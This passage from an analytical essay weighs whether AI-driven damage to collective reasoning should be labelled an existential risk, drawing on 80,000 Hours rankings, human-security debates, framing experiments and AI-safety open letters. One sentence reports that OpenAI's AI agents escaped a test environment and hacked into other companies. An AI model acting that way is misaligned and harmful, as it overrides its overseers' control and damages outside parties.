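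Stephen Clare makes a similar separation in *Great power conflict*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He puts the chance that a war directly and seriously damages humanity's long-term future this century at between 0.05% and 2%. That range excludes how hostility between great powers worsens other dangers. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the number of nuclear warheads in the world grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union also kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. Clare calls international tension an existential risk factor but doesn't quantify these indirect effects.

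Even with this separation, it is easy to count the same risk twice. In a rough calculation, Clare starts with an estimate of 0.01% for the existential risk from nuclear weapons over the next century and supposes that half of it comes from major wars. Adding similar amounts for conventional war, biological weapons, AI and future weapons gives 0.025% for war as a whole. Someone who then added the full 0.01% for nuclear weapons would count 0.005% twice and get 0.035% instead of 0.03%. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the organisation removed this overlap from its list in June 2025 by treating nuclear weapons as part of great power conflict.

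Clare also considers whether it is better to work on a factor or on the risks it affects. Reducing tension between great powers would lower five risks at once. But Clare guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific danger, such as a biotechnology disaster, by the same amount. If the five risks are of similar size, effort spent on conflict would do about half as much good as the same effort spent on one of them. Clare suggests working on a specific risk unless someone would be at least two or three times more effective working on war, but admits that the calculation is very rough.

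Likewise, the wide effects of epistemic degradation are a reason to work on it only if people can improve public reasoning at a reasonable cost. Tools for tracing claims to their sources might be cheap, but getting a divided public to use them could be as hard as preventing a war.

### Whether risk factors get neglected

Some people would accept this arithmetic and still want to call epistemic degradation an existential risk, because funders and researchers tend to organise their work around named risks. In the example above, a foundation that worked only on the 3% risk would count the 0.6 points that epistemic degradation adds to it and have no reason to care about the rest of the damage. If every funder reasoned like this, they would spend too little on the factor, and nobody would be responsible for it. Calling it an existential risk might get it a budget and a staff, and that benefit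 could outweigh an overestimate of two points.

This argument deserves to be taken seriously, but the evidence from career advice is mixed. In January 2026, Small Wars Journal reproduced a list from 80,000 Hours that ranked great power conflict fifth of nine problems, behind power-seeking AI, extreme concentrations of power, engineered pandemics and a group of emerging challenges. In 2022 the organisation had rated it only a "potential highest priority area", according to the EA Forum's *Great power conflict*. The list therefore gives a prominent place to a danger that Clare describes largely as a risk factor. It isn't a pure test of how risk factors are ranked, though, because a war could also destroy civilisation directly.

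Improving how institutions make decisions is much closer to epistemic degradation, and it did worse. In June 2025 80,000 Hours removed it from the main list along with two other "meta" problems, which concern people's ability to solve other problems. The organisation had always found these hard to rank against the problems they were supposed to help with. It still considered them very important and kept the articles online. This is fairly good evidence that factors can be left off a priority list because they don't fit its format.

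80,000 Hours has since listed better reasoning in another form. The emerging challenges on its ranking page include gradual disempowerment and the use of AI tools to improve humanity's decisions at critical moments. Such tools are a security factor, and they are on the list because they are specific to AI.

The organisation looks for problems where one more person would make the biggest difference, so a problem may rank low on this list because plenty of people already work on it. Climate change comes last of the nine, but by the organisation's figures it receives about 500 times the $1–2 billion a year that goes to preventing engineered pandemics.

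The number of people working on each problem is also evidence against the idea that the label decides which problems get attention. Clare estimates that about 13,000 people in the American government, think tanks and universities work on the most important questions about great power war. An earlier estimate counted about 400 people working on existential risks from AI. The more recent figure from 80,000 Hours for people reducing risks from AI is higher but still under 10,000, even though AI has topped its list since 2016.

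War and climate change have obvious victims and large institutions devoted to them, which probably affects their priority more than how philosophers classify them. Epistemic degradation has no obvious victims, but governments already spend heavily, for other reasons, on schools, courts and statistics offices, which help a society find out what is true. If anything is neglected, it is probably the narrower question of how AI is affecting these institutions. A funder could support work on that question through a separate budget for risk factors, without classifying epistemic degradation as an existential risk. Similarly, tobacco has had its own international treaty since 2003 without being classified as a disease.

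### The precedent of human security

Specialists in international security had a similar dispute in the 1990s. The political scientist Stephen Walt described the field in *The Renaissance of Security Studies* (1991) as the study of the threat, use and control of military force. Some scholars wanted it to include poverty, AIDS, drug abuse and damage to the environment. Walt agreed that these problems deserved attention, but objected that by the same logic child abuse and recessions would be security threats too. He thought that broadening the field this much would destroy its intellectual coherence and make it harder to solve any of these problems.

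The United Nations Development Programme took the opposite view in its *Human Development Report 1994*. It argued that most people feel insecure more because of worries about jobs, food, illness and crime than because they fear a world war. The report called freedom from such threats "human security" and divided it into seven kinds: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. This included protection from chronic problems such as hunger as well as from sudden disruptions. The Cold War had just ended, and the Programme openly wanted to change priorities. It hoped governments would put some of the money they saved on weapons into development.

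In *Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?* (2001), Roland Paris complained mainly that the usual definitions of human security were so broad and vague that they gave policymakers little help in choosing between competing goals. A minister might have money for only one of a clinic, a police station and a flood wall. All three would improve human security, so the concept doesn't help the minister choose. The minister still has to ask how many people each would help and how much, which was possible before anyone used the term.

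Gary King and Christopher Murray tried to solve this by making human security measurable. They proposed counting the years a person could expect to live above a minimum standard in areas such as income, health, education and political freedom. A government could then compare policies by how many such years each would add. Paris objected that the measure left out violence, which most people think of first when they hear "security". He thought human security might work better as the name of a branch of research than as a guide to policy.

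Other defenders wanted to limit threats by severity rather than by type. Taylor Owen suggested in 2004 that any threat should count if it was severe enough to endanger the vital core of people's lives. Definitions of existential catastrophe work similarly, since any cause can qualify if the loss is enormous and lasting. A threshold like this addresses Walt's worry that everything would become a security problem, but it doesn't fully address Paris's objection, because a minister still has to choose between the threats that meet it.

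Supporters of human security also credit the concept with helping to bring about the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 1998 agreement to create the International Criminal Court. Governments that promoted human security, Canada's in particular, worked hard for both. The concept may have helped these efforts, but it didn't start them. The international campaign against mines began in 1992, and Trinidad and Tobago had revived the proposal for a criminal court in 1989. Both efforts also dealt with violence against people, so a much narrower concept, one without food or jobs, would have covered them.

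Researchers on existential risk can compare very different dangers by how much of the future's expected value each puts at risk, a common measure that the early advocates of human security lacked. Widening the category therefore doesn't have to make ranking impossible, as long as someone estimates the lasting loss from each new danger. The Delphi study put ten kinds of harm on one scale but didn't ask about permanence. Its five most severe risks had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Their estimated chances of catastrophe varied more, from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, but the confidence intervals for even those two overlap.

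## How audiences respond to wider and more alarming labels

Researchers who call epistemic degradation an existential risk usually hope that people will take it more seriously, but the label could backfire in three ways. The term "existential risk" could lose force as it covers more cases (dilution). People could stop believing warnings because earlier ones came to nothing (false-alarm fatigue). Worry about one danger could also displace worry about another (crowding out). These effects are easy to confuse because each leaves an audience less concerned about something.

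| Effect | Example | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | A voter who has heard bad public debate called an existential risk shrugs when someone uses the term for misaligned AI | People who learn a wider meaning react less strongly to the term, or judge typical cases less serious, than people who learn a narrow one |
| False-alarm fatigue | A voter remembers five warnings about AI that came to nothing and ignores the sixth | People believe a new warning less after seeing earlier ones fail |
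| Crowding out | A voter starts worrying about the loss of a shared reality and stops caring whether a bank's AI discriminates | Raising concern about one danger lowers the concern, time or money that people give to another |

The remedies also differ. A stricter definition would prevent dilution but would not reassure people who have heard too many failed predictions, and making fewer predictions would not clarify a term that had become vague.

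### Whether a wider term loses its force

In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology's terms for harm, such as abuse, trauma and addiction, had spread horizontally to new kinds of harm and vertically to milder ones. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant a child intentionally and repeatedly attacking someone weaker. The term later spread horizontally to offices, shunning and the internet, and vertically to acts that were unintentional, happened only once or targeted someone just as powerful.

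Calling epistemic degradation an existential risk widens that term horizontally, to cover a new kind of harm. If the damage is repairable, the label also widens the term vertically, to cover a less severe harm, which makes it more natural to worry about diluting the term.

Haslam expected wider terms to have both benefits and costs. People who count neglect as abuse are more likely to act on it, but they might also come to see severe abuse as less exceptional. Evidence on this cost is mixed. In *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021) describe research in which people with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to think that workplace sexism had harmed the woman involved and that she deserved compensation. They also thought the men deserved more punishment. However, *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change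 with Social Science Applications* (2024) cites Dakin and colleagues (2023) for the view that broader concepts trivialise harm.

The sexism research compared people who already held different concepts, so it is weak evidence of how an audience responds when a speaker widens a term. People with broad concepts of harm also tend to be more empathetic and more concerned about injustice to others, and either trait could explain their judgments. A minister who hears epistemic degradation called an existential risk has not chosen the broader concept and may not share the concerns that led others to adopt it.

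Complaints about dilution often claim both that a term covers more cases and that it has lost force. Liao and Hansen (2026), in *Conceptual Inflation*, separate these two changes, and a term can widen without weakening. They add that more frequent use of a term is not evidence of either change. "Existential risk" might appear in more newspapers simply because more people are worried about AI.

In *Measuring conceptual inflation*, Hansen and Liao (2024) tested whether the word "racist" has broadened in meaning and lost moral force. Critics across the political spectrum say overuse has weakened it. The studies compared how people of different ages use the word, which assumes that people mostly keep the usage they learned when young. Across three studies, Hansen and Liao found equivocal signs that the word now covers slightly more, and no evidence that its moral force has fallen.

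Even the widening of a label can be partly a myth. In American texts from before 1967, Liao and Hansen counted 21 uses of "racist" about individuals and 20 about institutions, which suggests that the common story, in which the word spread from individuals to institutions only in the late 1960s, is wrong. Their earliest institutional example, dated 1942, is probably misdated, because another quotation attributed to the same magazine and year mentions Arthur Jensen's argument about race, which he published in 1969. But their next example is from 1949, still well before the late 1960s.

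"Existential risk" may be easier to dilute than "racist" because more of its force comes from a definition. Suppose, using invented figures, that every danger people call existential would destroy 95% of the future's value. If they then apply the term to just as many dangers that would destroy only 20%, someone who knows nothing about a danger except its label should expect a loss of about 58%. This listener is reasoning correctly, so the effect doesn't depend on a psychological bias. It would do little to weaken warnings about nuclear war, which people already fear without the label. It would matter more for a danger like misaligned AI, if a busy official knows little about it beyond the label.

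### What "climate emergency" changed

Advocates for action on climate change have already tried more alarming words. In 2019 the *Guardian* changed its style guide to prefer "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" to "climate change", which it thought "too passive and gentle" (Young, 2025, *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action*). Researchers have since tested these words on thousands of people and found that they make very little difference.

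Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, showed people news tweets that used one of the three terms and covered the impacts of climate change, actions against it, or both. The sample was 2,333 people, according to the New Statesman (2021). The choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, support for policies, intended political action or the belief that people could solve the problem together. "Climate emergency" made the news seem less credible and less newsworthy, though Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) describes this effect as small. The subject of the story mattered more than the term. News about impacts made people more afraid and less confident that anyone could do much about the problem.

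In a larger test, which Young describes, Goldwert and colleagues gave 6,132 people in 63 countries a definition of climate change under one of several names, including "global heating" and "climate emergency", and asked what they would do about it. About three quarters were willing to act, whichever name they had read. In a second experiment with 1,601 American adults, they added "global boiling" and again found no effect on willingness to act. The name also made no difference to concern or to support for policies such as carbon taxes.

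In one experiment, stronger terms drew slightly less concern. Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?*, randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to one of five terms. About 70% were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", 65% about a "crisis" or "emergency", and 48% about "climate justice", according to Grist. "Crisis" and "emergency" also did not increase people's sense of urgency. The researchers recommend familiar terms, because people who didn't recognise a term were generally less concerned and less willing to support policies. Goldwert and colleagues may have found no similar gap because they provided a definition.

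Averages can hide opposite reactions. Hung and Bayrak (2020), in *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, surveyed 1,892 people in Taiwan and found very similar overall responses to "climate change" and "climate crisis", but in some subgroups "crisis" produced a backlash on certain questions. Subgroup results are less reliable, because a researcher who examines enough subgroups will find a few differences by chance.

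These experiments varied how alarming a term was but kept the problem it named the same. They don't show what happens when a term is extended to a new problem, so they are poor evidence about dilution. They are better evidence that a stronger word won't win attention by itself. But most participants already had opinions about the climate, and a label might matter more for a danger people have never considered.

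The finding about familiarity is a problem for anyone who wants to call epistemic degradation an existential risk, because most people probably don't recognise either term. "AI could leave us unable to agree on what is true" might work better than both, and it doesn't imply that the harm would be permanent.

### When warnings come to nothing

False-alarm fatigue has the least direct evidence of the three effects. To test it, researchers would have to show people a series of warnings, some of which turn out to be false, and measure whether people believe the next one. The climate experiments mostly measured reactions to a term at a single point in time. "Climate emergency" may have seemed less credible because people had heard it too often, or because it sounded like campaigning the first time they heard it. Axios notes that long-term exposure to such terms could build support for action or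 lead some audiences to disengage.

People who often see a word in warnings about AI might also stop feeling anything when they read it, even if they still believe every warning. Liao and Hansen cite the linguist Joan Bybee, who argues that a very frequent stimulus loses its impact through habituation. The remedy would then be to repeat the word less often, whereas people who had stopped believing the warnings would need to see better predictions.

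Warnings about existential risks are unusually likely to look like false alarms, even when they are accurate. If experts correctly give each of ten independent dangers a 10% chance, on average nine will not happen. A listener who took each warning as a prediction that the danger would happen would conclude that the experts were nearly always wrong. Nobody would survive to record an extinction warning that came true, so the public record can contain only near misses and apparent mistakes.

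Adding epistemic degradation to the category might reduce false-alarm fatigue. Fabricated videos and invented citations already exist, so people would see some of the predicted harms occur. Slow erosion also has no predicted date that could pass without incident. But the wider label could dilute the term, because people who had watched an "existential" danger arrive and found life much the same might decide that the term means little.

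### Whether extinction displaces present harms

There is better evidence on crowding out, because critics of the existential risk movement have argued for years that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is causing now, such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

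The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, along with their opening text. Other groups read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of the *New York Times* to make the writing equally polished in every group.

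Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. They realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. In June they used all three questions. The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed average ratings, and an asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

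| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

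The headlines made people take existential harm a little more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only negative estimate for immediate harm came in May, when people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051).

This is the study's best evidence for distraction, but it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one per category. Judging by its P-value, the June result of +0.11 is compatible with a change between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so distraction could still exist but would have to be slight.

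*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and concludes that the existential headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harm. This conclusion is too strong, since only one of those increases survived the correction. The post is more convincing in questioning the claim that people are "more concerned" about immediate risks, because participants thought existential harm less likely than immediate harm but rated its potential impact about the same.

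The study also used ratings, and people can raise one rating without lowering another. Suppose a woman rates her worry about biased AI at 8 and about extinction at 4. After reading the headlines, she raises extinction to 5 and leaves bias at 8. Her worry about bias hasn't changed, but if she divides her attention in proportion to her worries, the share for bias falls from 67% to 62%. The first two experiments included rankings, which force a choice, but the published article uses the ratings to test for distraction.

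A city council or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which problems to fund all the time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

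Some critics say that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by encouraging hype and investment in AI. To show this, they would need evidence about causes as well as priorities. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made people worry about existential risk.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has since said he was wrong. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him distinguishing distraction in individual opinions from distraction among the groups that lobby for policy, and doubting that either has happened. A commenter on the same post points out that the experiments don't establish the reverse, that worry about present harms leaves concern about extinction intact. This matters because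 the wider label would put a present worry in a category that people associate with extinction.

### Misinformation on the other side of the line

No group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read that damage to collective reasoning was an existential risk. The researchers classed misinformation as an immediate harm, along with bias and job losses. A statistical analysis of the answers also showed that participants saw existential and immediate risks as two distinct categories. Someone who calls epistemic degradation existential is therefore asking the public to move it from the immediate category to the existential one.

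Calling epistemic degradation an existential risk could easily reduce concern about it. Participants in the experiments thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones. If a familiar worry about fake news is given a label that people associate with science fiction, they may start to think of it as remote. Alternatively, the label could make existential risk sound less like science fiction, because one example of it is already in the news. The experiments don't favor either prediction.

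They also compared existential threats with present harms and did not compare a narrow existential message with a broad one. A campaigner choosing between "AI could kill everyone" and "AI could permanently ruin humanity's future" would learn little from them.

### How to test the label directly

None of the three effects has strong support so far. There is some evidence for dilution, but the studies disagree and concern words other than "existential risk". The best evidence on crowding out suggests that there is little or none in individual opinion, though it could still affect budgets. False-alarm fatigue is plausible but almost untested. The closest evidence is a slight loss of credibility from the term "climate emergency".

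A direct test would give all participants the same short account of how AI might damage collective reasoning but vary the label. One group would read that the damage was an existential risk, another that it was a global catastrophic risk, and a third that it made other catastrophes more likely, while a fourth would see no label. Half of each group would also read that the damage would be permanent, and half that people could repair it within two generations. Without this second variation, researchers could not tell whether participants were reacting to the word "existential" or to the permanence it suggests. The researchers would then ask participants how credible the account was, how much it worried them and which policies they supported.

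The climate experiments suggest that any differences will be small, so a study would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two labels, researchers would need about 1,570 people per label, or roughly 6,300 in total. Testing whether the labels' effects differ between permanent and repairable damage would take several times as many people.

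Dilution needs a separate test because it concerns how people interpret the label when it is applied to other risks. Participants could read a list of four existential risks, three of them the same for everyone. The fourth would be an asteroid strike for half of them and epistemic degradation for the rest. Everyone would then rate the severity of nuclear war and of an unfamiliar danger described only as an existential risk. If participants whose list included epistemic degradation gave lower ratings to the unfamiliar danger but not to nuclear war, the label would have become less informative without making typical cases seem less serious.

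To test for crowding out, the researchers could give each participant real money to divide among charities that work on pandemics, AI discrimination, misinformation and malaria, so that giving more to one would mean giving less to the others. To test for false-alarm fatigue, they could show people real predictions from the past, vary how many had failed, and measure belief in a new one. Using real predictions would avoid frightening participants with invented warnings, but reading a list for five minutes is a poor substitute for living through years of failed predictions.

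The general public may also be the wrong audience to study, since officials and funders are the people most likely to give a problem higher priority because it is called "existential". But they are harder to recruit, and an experiment with 300 officials in two equal groups could reliably detect only a difference of about a third of a standard deviation or larger. Most effects of wording changes found so far have been smaller than that.

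## Which allies a wider label gains and loses

Laws on AI usually need support from groups that want different things. People who call epistemic degradation an existential risk often hope the wider label will bring in allies, such as teachers and journalists, who have little interest in superintelligence. It may well, but each new group has its own demands, and some earlier members of the coalition may decide they did better without the newcomers.

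### Three groups and seven policies

A group that campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI could widen its definition of existential risk to include damage to collective reasoning and the slow build-up of social harms. Two other groups could then join it, one representing workers whose employers use AI to monitor or replace them and another that wants to protect public knowledge. These groups are invented, but real campaigners have made most of their demands.

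| Policy | Extinction group | Workers' group | Public-knowledge group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on developing superintelligence | Main demand | Accepts | Indifferent |
| Outside testing of powerful models before release | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Legal liability for harm caused by AI | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Limits on software that monitors workers | Indifferent | Main demand | Indifferent |
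| Labels on AI-made content | Indifferent | Accepts | Main demand |
| Licences that let only a few companies train the largest models | Accepts | Opposes | Opposes |
| A public fact-checking service run by AI | Indifferent | Opposes | Accepts |

On its own, the extinction group would accept four of these policies. Once the workers' group joins, the two groups agree on three, because the workers don't want to protect the largest companies from competition. Only outside testing and legal liability have the active support of all three groups. Sartori described the same trade-off for concepts, where a term that covers more cases conveys less about each.

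None of the groups opposes the ban on superintelligence, the limits on monitoring or the labels, so each could back the others' main demands in return for help with its own. The coalition would then have five demands instead of two. It would have to drop only the licences and the fact-checking service, which the workers' group sees as a way to replace journalists.

But trading also gives the extinction group a reason to leave. Suppose it has 10 units of influence alone and two new groups bring 8 each. If the coalition divides its 26 units equally among the three groups' main demands, fewer than 9 go to the ban on superintelligence. The extinction group gains only if lawmakers take an alliance more seriously than the same groups lobbying separately. They often do, which is why coalitions exist, but a group that has spent years on one problem may not want to take that risk.

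### Whether a gradual view reconciles the two camps

Kasirzadeh hopes a wider view of existential risk would help settle an old quarrel between people who worry about extinction and people who worry about the harm AI is doing now. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* cites Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to warn about existential risk. In an interview, he distinguished his concerns from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of bias in AI, and did not consider hers "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this division is unsound because manipulation, surveillance and job losses could together cause an existential catastrophe. She wants researchers to study that possibility as seriously as they study superintelligence. She also expects the two camps to share methods, as they have before. Research on explaining models' decisions, at first aimed at social risks, led to methods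 for inspecting the inner workings of potentially dangerous models.

Counting epistemic degradation as an existential risk would remove a real grievance among people who work on it, who dislike being told that their work isn't serious. It might also help regulators notice harms that are on neither one office's list of social risks nor another's list of catastrophic risks.

People who agree about causes may still disagree about policy. For a sudden catastrophe caused by superintelligence, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. She proposes combining the two in tiers, but a government with a small staff and little legislative time would have to decide which to build first, and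 the two camps would probably disagree.

The accumulative view also divides the people who work on present harms. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants might do so for decades without destabilising anything, and its victims would again hear that their problem wasn't existential. Campaigners whose problem did qualify might still resent the suggestion that it matters because of what it could lead to.

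A rough test of this came in September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum, and the executives had changed the subject to a danger nobody could yet see. She thought it hardly mattered whether they were sincere. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

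Branko Marcetic called the debate about extinction largely beside the point in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). Yet his main example is one Kasirzadeh could have used. An American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly reported that it included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the mistake only after military planes had taken off to support a boarding party. Marcetic points out that a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear and threaten human survival. He also worries about "cognitive surrender", in which students let AI do their thinking.

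Marcetic therefore already believes that ordinary AI errors could lead to catastrophe, that AI is weakening people's reasoning, and that rogue AI is worth worrying about. He objects to the attention that hypothetical superintelligence gets, and a wider definition of existential risk wouldn't necessarily change that. It would be even less likely to win over Lennard, whose complaint is about who is giving the warnings and what they stand to gain. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that the public can worry about both kinds of harm, but they don't address executives' motives.

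The two columnists don't discuss the accumulative argument, and they can't speak for a whole movement. Still, the reaction to Bernie Sanders suggests that a new ally can annoy old ones. In April 2026 the senator joined union leaders to attack "AI oligarchs", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). He also hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who had long criticised the industry for exploiting workers, responded with *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), a podcast episode on his "descent into doomerism".

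### The case for saying that everyone could die

Other advocates have tried to gain allies by claiming less. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that the signatories included Hinton and the heads of the three leading AI labs: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. To sign, they didn't have to agree on what humanity's potential is or which policies would protect it.

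The blogger Scott Alexander defended this kind of plainness in a 2022 post, *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk*. Effective altruists had often introduced the subject through longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Alexander thought this was usually unnecessary, because someone who hears that AI might kill them and everyone they know will mostly want the same precautions as a longtermist.

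Alexander's advice is hard to follow for epistemic degradation, which might not kill anyone. The degradation harms people alive now, but it is existential only if later generations never recover. An advocate who uses the label therefore has to appeal to concern for the far future, which plain talk about death avoids.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need longtermism either, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, even if future people count for nothing. They think the usual longtermist argument justifies too much. If it is overwhelmingly bad for future generations never to exist, a government should impose extreme burdens on its citizens for a minuscule reduction in existential risk, which voters would not accept.

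Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, they calculate a risk of at least 17% over the next century. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.85% per decade. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an average American would have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

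A programme that lowered the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 190,000 American lives on average (0.001 × 5/9 × 340 million). At $10 million per life, which is in the range that American agencies use, it would be worth about $1.9 trillion.

The same method can justify spending on public reasoning without calling its decline existential. If better reasoning lowered the ten-year risk by a twentieth, or about 0.09 points, it would be worth nearly as much as the programme above. An advocate would have to show a reduction of that size, which is difficult but gives a sceptical treasury official something to check. The method won't persuade people like Ball, who distrust the industry's predictions, because so much of the 17% comes from AI.

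Shulman and Thornley also suggest that longtermists commit themselves to cost-benefit analysis in politics. This could reassure potential allies, who might otherwise worry about helping people who would one day demand enormous sacrifices. Longtermists could still try to persuade the public to pay for extras, such as refuges to help civilisation recover from a disaster.

Some people who feared extinction abandoned the label "AI safety" after others began using it for different problems. By the early 2020s, it covered chatbots that swore or gave biased answers as well as AI that might kill everyone, so a company could advertise its safety work without doing anything about extinction. On Twitter, people who cared mainly about extinction began to call their cause "AI notkilleveryoneism". The name is deliberately clumsy and very hard to stretch to other problems, but it is also hard to imagine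 in the title of a law, and it leaves out futures in which everybody survives under a permanent tyranny.

Blunt warnings can spread quickly, as one did in September 2026 when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why so many earlier warnings had not gone viral. Those failures are a good reason not to credit plain language alone for the spread of Coxon's warning.

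### What people will sign

Campaigners have combined dangers and demands in several ways, and comparing the signatories gives some idea of what attracts people and what puts them off.

| Statement | Danger | Request | Heads of leading AI companies who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, job losses and loss of control | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | Only Musk |
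| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | Make the risk a global priority | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None in the request itself | A ban until the technology is safe and the public wants it | None named in the organisers' announcement |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Progress too fast to understand or control | Government help in developing tools to slow AI if necessary | Amodei, with senior staff from rival companies |

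The guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* draws a similar contrast between the two statements from 2023. Heads of AI companies were willing to sign a statement that used the word "extinction", but not one that called for a pause or a ban. They seem to have cared more about what a statement asked for than about how broad or frightening a danger it described. This evidence is only suggestive, because the four statements appeared over more than three years, while AI was changing quickly.

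The superintelligence statement makes a short, strong demand for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. More than 50,000 people signed within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of AI, alongside Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. Evangelical leaders and Prince Harry also signed.

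The signatories had very different reasons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cited the chance of human extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and turn people into "slop junkies". The organisers' own list of dangers runs from unemployment and lost civil liberties to extinction. Nobody had to classify unemployment as an existential risk to sign, because everyone could support the ban for their own reasons.

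"Pacing the Frontier" makes a weaker request, that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign. A copy of the list from the day of publication (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. By September the list had more than 1,300, according to Fortune (2026).

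The letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). The timing must have helped attract signatures, but so did the wording. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. The drafters chose "pace" over "pause", asked only for preparations, and didn't spell out the existential danger. In thezvi's view, the word "stop" would have lost them many signatures.

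The letter's wording had to accommodate signatories with different views, as their comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. A colleague who signs as viemccoy opposed stopping and looked forward to many superintelligences living alongside humanity. Dean Ball had criticised the superintelligence statement in 2025 because it didn't explain how a ban would work. By 2026 he was working at OpenAI and signed the letter. He said he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary but wanted a plan for one.

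Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, was glad that the letter existed but accused it of "softpedaling". He complained that the phrase "emerging risks" lets readers think of today's security breaches while signatories think of AI that wipes out humanity. A wider meaning of "existential risk" would create much the same ambiguity. Such ambiguity helps people sign the same statement, but they may disagree when a government asks which risks it should deal with first.

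### Leaving cultural genocide out of the treaty

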